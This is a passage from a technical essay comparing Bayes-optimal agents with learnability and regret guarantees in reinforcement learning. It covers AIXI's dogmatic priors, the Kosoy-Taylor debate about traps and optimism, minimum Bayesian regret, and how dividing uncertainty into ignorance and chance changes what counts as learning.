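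The length of a program depends on its language, or more precisely on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for an agent that only predicts, because when it forecasts a computable sequence of zeros and ones, changing the machine changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for AIXI. For any computable policy π and any small number ε, there is a universal prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI do what π would do as long as π's expected future reward stays above ε.

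The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds one environment, ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν behaves identically to ξ. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives ν weight 1/(1+ε) and ξ the remaining ε/(1+ε). It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is initially 99% sure that departing from π leads to Hell. While it follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so its observations can't change this belief. Departing from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. Following π has the same value under both, so the agent follows π whenever that value exceeds 0.01.

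The threat of Hell can harm an agent even in an environment without traps, because the agent only has to consider traps possible. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while guessing at random would get half. In the bird's position, AIXI would stay with any lever that ever delivers seeds, even though every lever is safe. Leike and Hutter mention that an agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because no threat about the future can deter it.

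Discounting extends this to the agent's whole life. For any ε > 0, some dogmatic prior makes AIXI's value differ from π's by less than ε in every environment. This is because discounting makes rewards after some step k contribute less than ε to the value. There are finitely many histories up to that length, and π's expected reward is positive after each of them, so the threshold below which AIXI deviates from π can be set lower than the smallest of these expected rewards. AIXI then imitates π for the first k steps, and its later actions can change the value by less than ε.

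A second construction gives a universal prior under which every policy is Bayes-optimal, provided the agent cares only about its first m steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, the machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program and flips the agent's action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. Since all strings of m bits have equal weight, the actions that reach the environment are uniformly random whatever the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

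### What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

These results undermine claims that AIXI is the best possible agent in some objective sense. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward in a universal mixture, because they viewed intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. If they use different ones, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

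Another way to make AIXI fail is to keep the agent and change the measure that scores it. The new measure puts 99% of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to Hell and every other action leads to Heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

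AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. Suppose a rival to some policy π acts differently from π after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it cannot do at least as well as π in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine.

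Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, so it is hard to dismiss dogmatic priors as artificial and say that a sensible designer would choose a natural machine. One proposal is to accept a machine only if a short program makes it imitate a standard reference machine, and another short program makes the reference machine imitate it. This would exclude the machine that scrambles actions, which needs m extra bits to imitate the reference machine, a large number for a long-lived agent. But the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits. The number of extra bits the reference machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one grows with the complexity of π, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be. The proposal therefore seems to allow a dogmatic prior for a completely idle agent. It also requires somebody to choose the reference machine.

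Bayes-optimality does guarantee that, as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value, as long as the true environment is among its hypotheses. The agent that never lifts its arm correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 per step. It can be wrong only about actions it doesn't take, and it gets no observations that would correct those errors.

More recent work on AIXI has the same gap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations and share a world with other such agents. If the true world is among their hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth. This result does not require the future to resemble the past or agents to be able to recover from errors. In the long run, each agent's policy is close to the best response to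 its own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Taylor's case for giving up on learnability

Kosoy described Bayesian paranoia in a 2018 argument with the researcher Jessica Taylor about how to define intelligence. Kosoy wanted a definition based on regret. No learnable class can contain both two-button environments, so Kosoy asked what sort of assumption would exclude one of them. Taylor thought it wrong to exclude either.

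Taylor starts from the premise that an agent making decisions for a whole civilisation may really face a choice in which no policy is guaranteed to succeed. A standard that demands guaranteed success is therefore wrong for these decisions, although it may suit limited optimisation problems. The alternative is an agent like AIXI, which maximises expected utility under a fixed prior and offers no guarantee across a broad class of environments. Designers should then focus on finding a good prior. Taylor expected learning theory to help with that, but not to produce by itself an algorithm that people could trust with big decisions.

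An example shows what Taylor feared from agents designed for learnability. Suppose a posterior sampler assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Each time the sampler draws a hypothesis, it has a 5% chance of starting the war. After 20 draws from the same beliefs, the chance that it has started the war is 64%. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs both possibilities by their probabilities before acting, so it would start the war only if the imagined benefit were enormous.

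The first part of Taylor's argument follows from the two-button result if both environments are possible. Kosoy accepted the result and looked for a narrower class of environments. One idea was that humanity lives in a fairly forgiving environment, because a single person or small group can rarely do anything that ruins everyone, and large groups rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then resemble episodic learning, with each life as an episode.

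Taylor objected that people avoid large-scale traps by thinking ahead. Nobody tests theories of nuclear deterrence by starting wars, and dealing with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took scientific and political knowledge that no one is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that people learn such things from earlier generations, as one would expect from the comparison with episodes. Governments also acted on CFCs only after some damage was visible, so the case offers little evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. Kosoy hoped to describe a class of environments where an agent can always learn enough about a trap before it gets there.

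Taylor had no objection to studying such environments but doubted that ours is one of them. Neither side could settle this with examples, because the traps humanity has avoided are weak evidence about the ones ahead. Kosoy also speculated that if humanity has survived because its environment is forgiving, that is a bad sign for its chances with AI.

### Does an agent's success need an explanation?

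Kosoy conceded that one could drop regret bounds and ask only for algorithms that approach Bayes-optimality, but thought this was the wrong approach, partly because even approximate Bayes-optimality appears to be computationally intractable for many classes. Kosoy's main reason was that people call agents intelligent when they succeed in the actual world. People who fear a hostile AI fear that it would kill them in this universe, and its failure in some other possible universe would not reassure them. If intelligence only meant doing well on average over a broad set of possible worlds, the success of intelligent agents in this one would be a coincidence.

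Taylor answered that evolution selects the prior. If animals run something like AIXI, and some simple prior lets such an animal do well in our world, then selection among many simple priors leaves animals that do well here, because the others die out. This argument doesn't need a theorem about most environments.

This is a good answer to the charge of coincidence, but it assumes that some simple prior works well in our world. For an agent with unlimited computing power, that would be true if the laws of physics are simple, because the agent could be born knowing them and calculate the rest. Nobody has a similar argument for agents with limited computing power, which include all animals.

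Selection also does not easily explain another of Kosoy's points, that general intelligence evolved in a rather restricted environment and turned out to work far outside it. Suppose our ancestors had a dogmatic prior under which they expected Hell as soon as they departed from their usual ways of finding food and escaping predators. They would have behaved just as they did and survived just as well, at least while their surroundings stayed the same. Under those conditions, selection would not favour a prior that also lets its owner build rockets over the dogmatic one, so something else must have. A changing environment could have made rigid behaviour less successful, or flexible priors may be easier for evolution to find.

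Kosoy favoured an explanation of the second kind. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each fitted to one ancestral problem, it would be astonishing that it could also land people on the moon. If a simple method solves a very broad range of problems, evolution might well have found it while solving a few of them. Another participant in the discussion proposed an intermediate explanation, in which intelligence consists of many separate innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. This would also account for the moon landing, without requiring any single property that a theorem could express. So human versatility is evidence for some kind of general competence, but it does not show that this competence takes the form of a regret bound.

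### The record of optimism

Kosoy's last argument was that rational people seem to be somewhat optimistic by default, and that this has served them well. The first scientists to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Serious worries about particular experiments came much later, when physicists knew enough to name a specific danger. Edward Teller asked during the Manhattan Project whether an atom bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and serious worries arose again before the start of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator.

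The record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to observe it if an early experiment had destroyed the world. It also fits Taylor's view as well as Kosoy's, since a Bayes-optimal scientist whose prior gives very little weight to world-ending sparks would have done the same experiments. The example shows that a paranoid prior would have been harmful, which both accepted. They disagreed about whether to exclude paranoia through the definition of a good agent or through the choice of its prior.

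*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) presented the most developed theory of optimistic agents at the time. Kosoy mentioned the theory but was not persuaded by its details. Sunehag and Hutter start from axioms about rational preferences. The strictest version implies that the agent maximises expected reward under some prior, which is appropriate if it can plan its entire life in advance. For agents that can plan only a short way ahead, they loosen the axioms so that the agent may act on its most favourable hypothesis.

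Their example is a choice between an option that returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another that returns between 0.2 and 0.85. If all values in each range are equally likely, the averages are 0.75 and 0.525, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the first option. An optimist tries the second because it might return 0.85. Optimism can be sensible for an agent that will face the same choice thousands of times, but an agent that plans over its whole life would account for the later rounds without it.

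By loosening the axioms, Sunehag and Hutter obtain guarantees that hold in every environment in the class. But like asymptotic optimality, these guarantees don't count past mistakes, so an agent can also satisfy them by destroying itself. For classes with traps, Sunehag and Hutter suggest that the agent first exclude every action that leads to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then choose optimistically among the rest. In the two-button example, this rule excludes both buttons. It also makes paranoia worse. An agent that follows it refuses to lift its arm even if the probability of Hell is one in a billion, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent refuses only if that probability is more than 1 in 6.

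Kosoy sketched a different way to build optimism in, by changing the prior. Leaving aside a small random disturbance of the agent's policy, the optimistic prior ξ is a solution of

ξ(μ) ∝ ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · regret in μ of the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ)

where ξ₀ is an ordinary universal prior and β sets the degree of optimism. A hypothesis loses weight if the agent would do badly under it. Kosoy thought that an agent with such a prior would probably discard the hypothesis in favour of nuclear war. Its initial policy would be to avoid war, because that is right under the likelier hypothesis, so its regret would be higher under the other one.

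Taylor called this a hack. It makes the agent assume that the world is generally favorable to it, without specifying how. In the two-button example, suppose β = 5 and the agent presses A. Its regret is 0 in X and 1 in Y, so the formula raises the probability of X from 50% to 99.3%, and given these beliefs, A is the right button to press. But the same calculation works for B, so the agent becomes almost certain that whichever button it picks is the right one, before it has observed anything.

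The formula also does not reliably prevent paranoia. In the arm example with β = 5, one solution lowers the probability of Hell from 20% to 2%, and the agent lifts its arm. In another, the agent stays still and the probability rises to 29%, because staying still causes regret only in the world where lifting is safe. Kosoy foresaw that there might be several solutions and suggested accepting only Pareto-efficient ones, but this does not settle the button example, where the two solutions are equally good.

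Taylor preferred to base optimism on specific facts about the world. The laws of physics are the same everywhere. Most effects of a local action stay local and soon die out. Small things often behave like large ones, so one can try something on a city before trying it on a nation. An agent that knows these facts has reason to expect that lifting an arm will not end the world, and to be careful with the few actions whose effects do spread. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and added that several of them amount to saying humanity can undo most changes as long as nobody pushes the world too hard in one direction.

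This is the better account of why optimism about arms is justified, but it is a list of observations, not yet a prior. Taylor admitted that specifying the right prior directly seems hard. The dogmatic priors show that a prior can include every computable environment, favour simple ones, and still ruin the agent. To exclude such priors, one has to say what a good prior achieves. Saying that it works well in the world we live in sets a requirement about a particular environment, which is the kind of requirement Kosoy wanted the definition of intelligence to contain.

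### Kosoy's later arguments

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returned to the question in 2023 in its discussion of frequentist guarantees, which hold in every environment of a class and not only on average over the prior. Two of its three arguments develop points from 2018. The first is that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we observe only one, and no realistic agent has that one among its hypotheses because it is too complex for the agent to simulate. So there is no obvious reason to expect Bayes-optimal agents to do well in our universe, or to expect agents that do well in it to be Bayes-optimal. The second is again that humans evolved to gather berries and run away from lions but can also write code and design rockets.

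The remaining argument, which is new, starts from Kosoy's proposal that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent therefore learns which hypothesis is true when its behaviour converges to the best behaviour for that hypothesis. With a frequentist guarantee, designers know that this will happen and how much data it will take. They need to know this if, for example, an AI is supposed to learn what humans value, because someone has to check that it can get enough information in a practical amount of time. Bayes-optimality provides no such estimate, and the agent that never lifts its arm shows that a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn.

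The proposal works well for facts that the agent can learn in time. But an agent that presses the wrong button immediately learns with certainty which environment it is in, and behaves as well as possible from then on. Its regret is still 1. Regret therefore measures learning only when the agent does not learn by falling into the trap.

Kosoy largely accepts this, and blames the problem of traps on the usual definition of a frequentist guarantee rather than on AIXI. Kosoy makes the same judgement about a game without traps, in which the agent must find an n-bit password by trial and error. The game is simple to describe and the agent can always try again, but a 40-bit password takes about 550 billion attempts on average. No agent could do better, so no agent can meet a guarantee of quick learning in every simple environment, even when all mistakes are reversible. This moves some way towards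 Taylor's 2018 position, although Kosoy wants to find a better guarantee rather than do without one.

Kosoy suggests a possible better guarantee in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an explainer by another writer. Kosoy writes that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have a Bayesian regret that goes to 0 in the limit for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is the regret averaged over the hypotheses according to the prior. Kosoy believes this also holds for algorithms that train neural networks, although nobody yet knows for which prior.

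This version no longer requires success in every environment of a class fixed in advance, but it still excludes a prior divided equally between the two buttons, under which every policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2. Without the word "natural", the requirement would be trivial to meet. An agent that always presses A has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to X, just as an idle agent is almost perfectly intelligent for some choice of universal machine.

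## When the two requirements agree, and how this depends on dividing up uncertainty

A prior is learnable if some family of policies brings its Bayesian regret down to 0 as γ approaches 1. Learnability therefore depends on the lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can reach at each γ, which has a simple formula.

### The least possible regret

So far a hypothesis and the environment it describes have been the same thing, but from here on it helps to separate them. Let h be a hypothesis with prior probability ζ(h), and let ρ(h) be the environment that h describes. The least possible Bayesian regret is

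Rg(γ) = E[V(ρ(h), γ)] − V(ζ*, γ)

The first term is what the agent could expect if h were drawn from the prior and revealed to it before it acted. The second term is the most the agent can expect in the mixture ζ* without this information. Rg is therefore how much the agent loses in expectation by not knowing which hypothesis is true. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this quantity the minimum Bayesian regret and interprets it as the inherent difficulty of the learning problem, since it does not depend on any particular algorithm.

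For the two buttons, an informed agent gets 1 and an uninformed agent gets 1/2, so Rg is 1/2. In the arm example, an informed agent lifts its arm only when that is safe, so it expects 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. An uninformed agent stays still and gets 0.5, so Rg is 0.08 at every γ.

Rg is never negative. The amount a Bayes-optimal policy earns in the mixture, V(ζ*, γ), is the average of what it earns under each hypothesis. Under each hypothesis it earns at most V(ρ(h), γ), so its average is at most the first term of Rg. Hutter summarizes this in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, remarking that mixing environments can never increase performance.

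The Bayesian regret of any policy π then splits into two parts, as Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) note in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*:

Bayesian regret of π = Rg(γ) + [V(ζ*, γ) − V(π, ζ*, γ)]

No policy can avoid the first part. The second part is the policy's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy. The Bayes-optimal policy has no shortfall, so it attains Rg. In the arm example, an agent that stays still has a regret of 0.1 with probability 0.8, which averages to 0.08. An agent that lifts its arm has a regret of 0.5 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.10. Of that 0.10, 0.08 is unavoidable and 0.02 comes from a bad decision.

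If Rg goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, a policy's Bayesian regret goes to 0 exactly when its shortfall does, so the policies that learn are the same as the asymptotically Bayes-optimal ones. If Rg does not go to 0, no policy learns, but the shortfall still separates good decisions from bad ones, so only Bayes-optimality can guide the choice of policy.

An average can hide a bad result in one environment, but only up to a point. The regret under h contributes ζ(h) times its size to the Bayesian regret, and no other contribution is negative, so

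regret of π in ρ(h) ≤ (Bayesian regret of π) / ζ(h)

In the arm example, this limits the motionless agent's regret in the safe world to at most 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, which equals its actual regret. So if there are finitely many hypotheses, all with positive probability, and the Bayesian regret goes to zero, then the regret in every environment also goes to zero.

Hutter uses this inequality to prove that the Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable class that can be learned at all, provided every hypothesis has positive prior probability. Suppose some family of policies has regret going to 0 in every environment. For any ε > 0, a finite number of hypotheses has all but ε of the prior probability, and the rest add at most ε to the average regret, so the family's Bayesian regret also goes to 0. The Bayes-optimal policies do at least as well on average, so by the inequality their regret goes to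 0 in each environment too. A designer who finds any learning algorithm for such a class therefore knows that Bayes-optimal agents learn it as well. Hutter's example is an algorithm that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps and then follows the best policy for what it has observed. In any MDP where some policy keeps visiting every state, the algorithm's average loss per step is at most a constant times m^(−1/3).

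The least possible regret, Rg, depends on the prior. For finite classes of MDPs and a finite horizon, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the largest Rg over all priors equals the lowest worst-case regret of any policy. For example, suppose the two-button problem has a third button C, which gives 0.6 forever. If the agent gives environment X probability p, Rg is the smallest of p, 1−p and 0.4. Its largest value is 0.4, which is also the regret of an agent that always presses C.

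### Priors that contain traps and are still learnable

Traps do not always keep Rg away from 0, as the agent that could test the buttons repeatedly has already shown. The formula also gives the rate at which Rg falls. Each result of the test, which takes 10 steps and is right 9 times in 10, multiplies the odds in favour of the indicated button by 9. If the agent waits until one button is k results ahead, it presses the wrong one with probability 1/(1+9ᵏ). Waiting takes about 1.25k tests on average, or 12.5k steps, and each step of delay costs about 1−γ of the available reward. Therefore

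Rg(γ) ≤ 1/(1+9ᵏ) + 12.5k · (1−γ)

The first term shrinks by a factor of nine with each extra result, while the second grows only in proportion to k. If the agent lets k grow slowly as γ approaches 1, both terms go to zero. With the best choice of k, Rg is about 0.19 at γ = 0.99, 0.036 at γ = 0.999 and 0.005 at γ = 0.9999.

The wrong button is still deadly, but an agent with a long life loses a negligible amount by identifying it. This makes precise Kosoy's hope, in the 2018 discussion with Taylor, that we can learn enough about the dangers in our world before we meet them. But it also weakens that hope as an assumption about the world. No single environment has the property of being learnable in time, because that depends on which other environments the agent has to distinguish from it. Kosoy conceded that the assumption might only amount to assuming that the prior is learnable, which can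 itself be computationally hard to check. One way to make the assumption more specific is to require that the agent starts with some actions it knows are safe and can discover more safe actions by using them.

### Disagreement at a fixed horizon, without any traps

The agreement between the two requirements holds in the limit. At a fixed horizon they can come apart even if every mistake is reversible.

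Suppose the bird knows that one lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every step. A second lever gives 0.6 on every step with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and a single try reveals which. The try gives 0.12 on average, so the bird gives up 0.38 compared with pulling the known lever, for a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.1 on every later step. This is worthwhile only if the bird looks more than 20 steps ahead or, with discounting, if γ is above 0.95. Given its prior, a bird with a shorter horizon is right never to try the second lever. If that lever happens to be the better one, the bird loses 0.1 on every step for the rest of its life.

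Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved a general result of this kind. They compared Bayes-optimal agents with a guarantee called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). An algorithm has this guarantee if, in every MDP, with probability at least 1−δ,

Vᵖ(sₜ) ≥ V*(sₜ) − ε

on all but a limited number of steps t. Here Vᵖ(sₜ) and V*(sₜ) are the rewards that the algorithm and the best policy for the true MDP can expect over the next H steps from the current state. The number of exceptions may grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, H, 1/ε and 1/δ.

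The proof that Bayes-optimal agents lack the guarantee uses two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent must estimate, and otherwise 0. The other gives a known, fixed reward slightly below 3/4. After n tries of the uncertain action, the agent's estimate is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n. For an agent that plans H steps ahead, the benefit of learning from another try shrinks like 1/n, because a single result hardly changes the estimate and H steps are too few to exploit small improvements. The likely error therefore eventually exceeds the benefit of another try. With probability more than 0.15, a run of bad luck makes the uncertain action look worse than the fixed one, and the agent switches. It never switches back, because it learns nothing new from the fixed action. It then falls short on infinitely many steps, while the guarantee allows only a limited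 number.

Algorithms with the PAC-MDP guarantee avoid this by exploring more than is worthwhile within their horizon. The one that Kolter and Ng use for comparison adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to the estimated reward of each action, so the incentive to explore shrinks no faster than the likely error. The extra exploration reduces reward in the meantime, and the loss it protects against is small. In the proof, the gap between the two actions is 3/(128H²) for an agent with the incentive that Kolter and Ng calculate, or about 0.0002 per step at H = 10. They describe the case as fairly extreme. But the gap can be much larger under a pessimistic prior, as the bird's loss of 0.1 per step shows.

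PAC-MDP also differs from learnability in how it treats traps. Like asymptotic optimality, it ignores past mistakes, so every policy satisfies it in the two-button problem, even one that falls into the trap, which is the only loss that matters there. In other problems, it rules out the Bayes-optimal agent's sensible decisions to skip a little exploration. The agent stops skipping this exploration as γ approaches 1. Once γ is high enough for the bird to try the second lever, Rg is 0.4(1−γ), which is 0.0004 at γ = 0.999.

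### Ignorance and chance

The second term of Rg depends only on the mixture ζ*, but the first depends on how one divides that mixture into hypotheses, and there is often more than one way to do this.

Kosoy pointed this out with the two buttons. We can replace the two environments with a single environment Z that contains a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, A leads to Heaven and B to Hell, and if it lands tails, the reverse. An agent that knows it is in Z knows exactly how the environment works, but not how the coin will land, so the best expected reward it can get is 1/2. The first term of Rg is now 1/2 instead of 1, and Rg falls from 1/2 to 0. But each button still has an even chance of leading to Heaven or Hell, so every policy has the same expected reward as before.

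Pressing B is a trap in X, because A would have led to Heaven, but neither button is a trap in Z, where both are worth 1/2. The definition of a trap applies to a single environment, so whether an action is a trap depends on what one counts as a single environment.

In one intermediate division, the hypotheses are two loaded coins, each with a prior probability of 1/2, one favouring A three times in four and the other favouring B to the same degree. The mixture is the same as before, but an informed agent can now expect 3/4, so Rg is 1/4. Merging hypotheses never raises Rg, because by Hutter's inequality the value of a merged environment is at most the average value of its parts. Merging all the hypotheses into one makes Rg 0 for any prior.

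The difference lies in how one classifies the agent's uncertainty. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls uncertainty about which h is true epistemic (ignorance) and the randomness that remains within ρ(h) aleatoric (chance). Regret counts the agent's losses from ignorance but not from chance. Machine learning researchers do not use these terms consistently, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the popular interpretation attaches several different quantities to the same two concepts. The distinction is exact in the formula for Rg, but someone has to decide which uncertainty belongs in each category before applying the formula.

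The same dependence appears in problems without traps or lasting consequences. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) consider two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, independently on each step. One can also describe the second action as having a hidden setting, redrawn before every step, that determines whether it gives the reward. No observer could tell the two descriptions apart. Under the first description, an agent that always takes the first action has no regret. Under the second, the agent is compared with an oracle that knows the hidden setting and averages 0.9 per step, so the same agent has a regret of 0.1T over T steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that this measure can make an optimal agent look bad, and they look for definitions that depend only on what the agent can experience.

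### The password game

In these examples, it seems natural to count the unknown as chance because the agent cannot learn it in time to use it. Kosoy's password game, which has no traps, is harder to classify because the agent can learn the secret if it lives long enough.

The agent sits at a terminal and types bits. After n bits, the terminal unlocks if they match a secret password. Otherwise, it clears the entry and the agent has to start again. While the terminal is unlocked, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step and can stay in that state or restart the game. In every other state the reward is 0.

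If all 2ⁿ passwords are equally likely, the agent needs about half that many attempts on average. For any fixed n, the regret from this delay goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the prior is learnable. But the agent may need an extremely long life to benefit from this. At γ = 0.999999, the lowest possible regret is about 0.005 for a 10-bit password, 0.95 for a 20-bit password and almost 1 for a 40-bit password.

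Kosoy uses this game to rule out a guarantee of quick learning in which regret grows only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and its diameter. Here the shortest description is about n bits long, since it has to include the password, and the diameter is about 2n steps, but the number of attempts is exponential in n. Hutter's m^(−1/3) bound does not contradict this, because its constant depends on how long random actions take to reach every state, and random typing needs about 2ⁿ attempts to unlock the terminal.

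As with the buttons, one can treat the password as chance. There is then a single hypothesis, a terminal with a randomly chosen password, and Rg is 0 at every γ. The agent still types one password after another, but it is no longer expected to know the right one in advance. Which division is appropriate can depend on the horizon. Treating the password as chance seems fairer for an agent whose horizon is far shorter than 2ⁿ steps, while a much longer-lived agent can reasonably be expected to find the password.

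Kosoy suggests looking for a principled division in algorithmic statistics, a field that separates the structure in data from the noise. Any string of bits can be written as the output of a program run on some input. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program for which the program and input together are nearly as short as possible. It measures the string's structured information, and the input contains the rest. For the password game, the program would describe how the terminal works, which counts as something to learn, and the input would be the n secret bits, which count as chance. A password of forty zeros is different, because a short program can produce it, and an agent with a prior that favours simplicity would try it early. Kosoy hopes for regret bounds that treat the two kinds of information separately, but presents this as a research direction, not a result.

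### Learnable information

When a prior is not learnable, Kosoy proposes to keep the mixture ζ* and look for another way to divide it so that Rg goes to 0. The new division consists of a set of hypotheses H′, a prior ζ′ over them, and environments ρ′(h) whose mixture is again ζ*. The facts that distinguish the hypotheses in H′ are then learnable information, although other facts about the world may not be.

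Suppose one button leads to Hell and the other to a room with two levers. One lever gives an average reward of 0.6 per step, and the other gives 0.5. The agent does not know which button or which lever is better, and considers all four combinations equally likely. The table gives the values in the limit as γ approaches 1.

| What counts as ignorance | Value for an informed agent | Value for an uninformed agent | Rg in the limit |
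|---|---|---|---|
| Button and lever | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Button only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lever only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The prior over all four combinations is not learnable, but which lever is better is learnable information. How fast Rg goes to 0 in the third row shows how much experience the agent needs to find the better lever. Kosoy made the proposal mainly because such a measure of how much data learning takes should make sense even for agents with unlimited computing power and in worlds that contain traps.

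Information is "learnable" here if an agent without it does as well in the long run as an agent that had it from the start. This is broader than the usual meaning, because it includes facts the agent has no use for as well as facts it discovers in time. Half of all agents, for example, go to Hell and never see a lever, so they never find out which lever is better, but knowing would not help them.

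Kosoy expects that there will typically be many learnable divisions, and describes them geometrically. If the agent gives X probability p, the value of the two-button problem is the larger of p and 1−p, which forms a V when plotted against p, with its lowest point at p = 1/2. A division replaces p with several probabilities that average to p, and Rg is 0 if their points on the graph all lie on the same arm of the V. For example, pressing A is optimal at p = 0.7, and would still be optimal if the agent learned that the probability was 0.5 or 0.9, so a division into these two hypotheses is learnable. At p = 1/2, any division into different probabilities has points on both arms, so the agent's best choice of button would depend on which hypothesis it learned was true.

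### Is learnability only bookkeeping?

One objection is that learnability seems to be a matter of notation if anyone can make any prior learnable by declaring the agent's uncertainty to be chance. Merging two hypotheses into one in the theory does not make the buttons any safer for the agent to press.

The objection is right about the agent but overlooks how merging hypotheses changes the guarantee. With a single hypothesis, vanishing regret means only that the agent does nearly as well as the best policy for the mixture, which is asymptotic Bayes-optimality. Dividing the mixture more finely compares the agent with a better-informed policy. Merging hypotheses makes the guarantee easier to meet by weakening it, so a claim that an agent can learn is meaningful only if it specifies what the agent can learn. The division can also reflect a physical difference. If the buttons are already wired,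 an electrician could tell the agent which one to press, and Rg is the most the agent should pay for that advice. No one could give such advice if a coin flip decides the outcome after the press.

The reply would be stronger if one division were better than all the others. A result of this kind exists for agents that only predict. *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1997) starts from the fact that one random process can be divided into hypotheses in infinitely many ways. For example, if someone tosses a coin with an unknown bias forever, one can treat the whole process as a single hypothesis, have one hypothesis for each possible bias, or have one for each infinite sequence of heads and tails. Dividing by sequence is too fine, because no amount of observation lets anyone predict the tosses as if they knew the whole sequence. A single hypothesis is too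 coarse, because it leaves out how often the coin lands heads, a pattern that the observer will discover.

Jackson and colleagues therefore impose two conditions. An observer who knows only the mixture must eventually predict as well as one who knows the true hypothesis, and for someone who knows the true hypothesis, early observations must not affect forecasts of the distant future. The later version of their work, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (1999), calls hypotheses that meet the second condition "sufficient for prediction". Under an assumption that excludes processes which keep introducing new unknowns forever, a division that meets both conditions exists and is essentially unique, so the line between ignorance and chance is not arbitrary, at least for prediction. For the coin, this is the division by bias.

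This does not settle the question for agents that act, because a predictor loses nothing by learning late. Suppose the agent always presses A and an observer tries to predict its rewards. The first reward reveals whether they will be 1 or 0 forever, so the natural division for the observer is into X and Y, but the agent has a regret of 1/2 under that division.

If one measures learning by regret instead, there may be no best division. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin before the game, and A leads to Heaven if the coins match and B does if they differ. An agent that knows only one coin's result still faces even odds, so dividing the mixture by either coin alone gives an Rg of 0. But an agent that knows both results always reaches Heaven, so dividing by both coins gives an Rg of 1/2. Each coin alone is learnable information but the pair is not, so there is no finest learnable division.

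Someone therefore has to choose how to divide the uncertainty, and the choice depends on what the guarantee is for. If the guarantee is meant to show that an AI will learn what humans value, uncertainty about human values has to count as ignorance. If a designer counts it as chance, Rg may well be 0, but the guarantee then holds even for an AI that never learns what they value.

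## How hard it is to compute Bayes-optimal behaviour

So far we have ignored the computation an agent needs to find its Bayes-optimal policy. If the agent knows its MDP, it can find the best policy in polynomial time, which means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An agent that starts with a prior over several MDPs has a much harder task, because its plan has to cover everything it might learn along the way.

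### Planning over beliefs

The standard method, which Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba formulated in 1959, turns the unknown MDP into a larger known one. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, call a state of this larger MDP a hyperstate. It is a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b lists the agent's current probabilities for the hypotheses. An action moves the agent to a new state t, and seeing t changes b to b′ by Bayes' rule. The most the agent can expect is then

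V(s, b) = (1−γ) · R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ b(h) · T_h(t | s, a) · V(t, b′)

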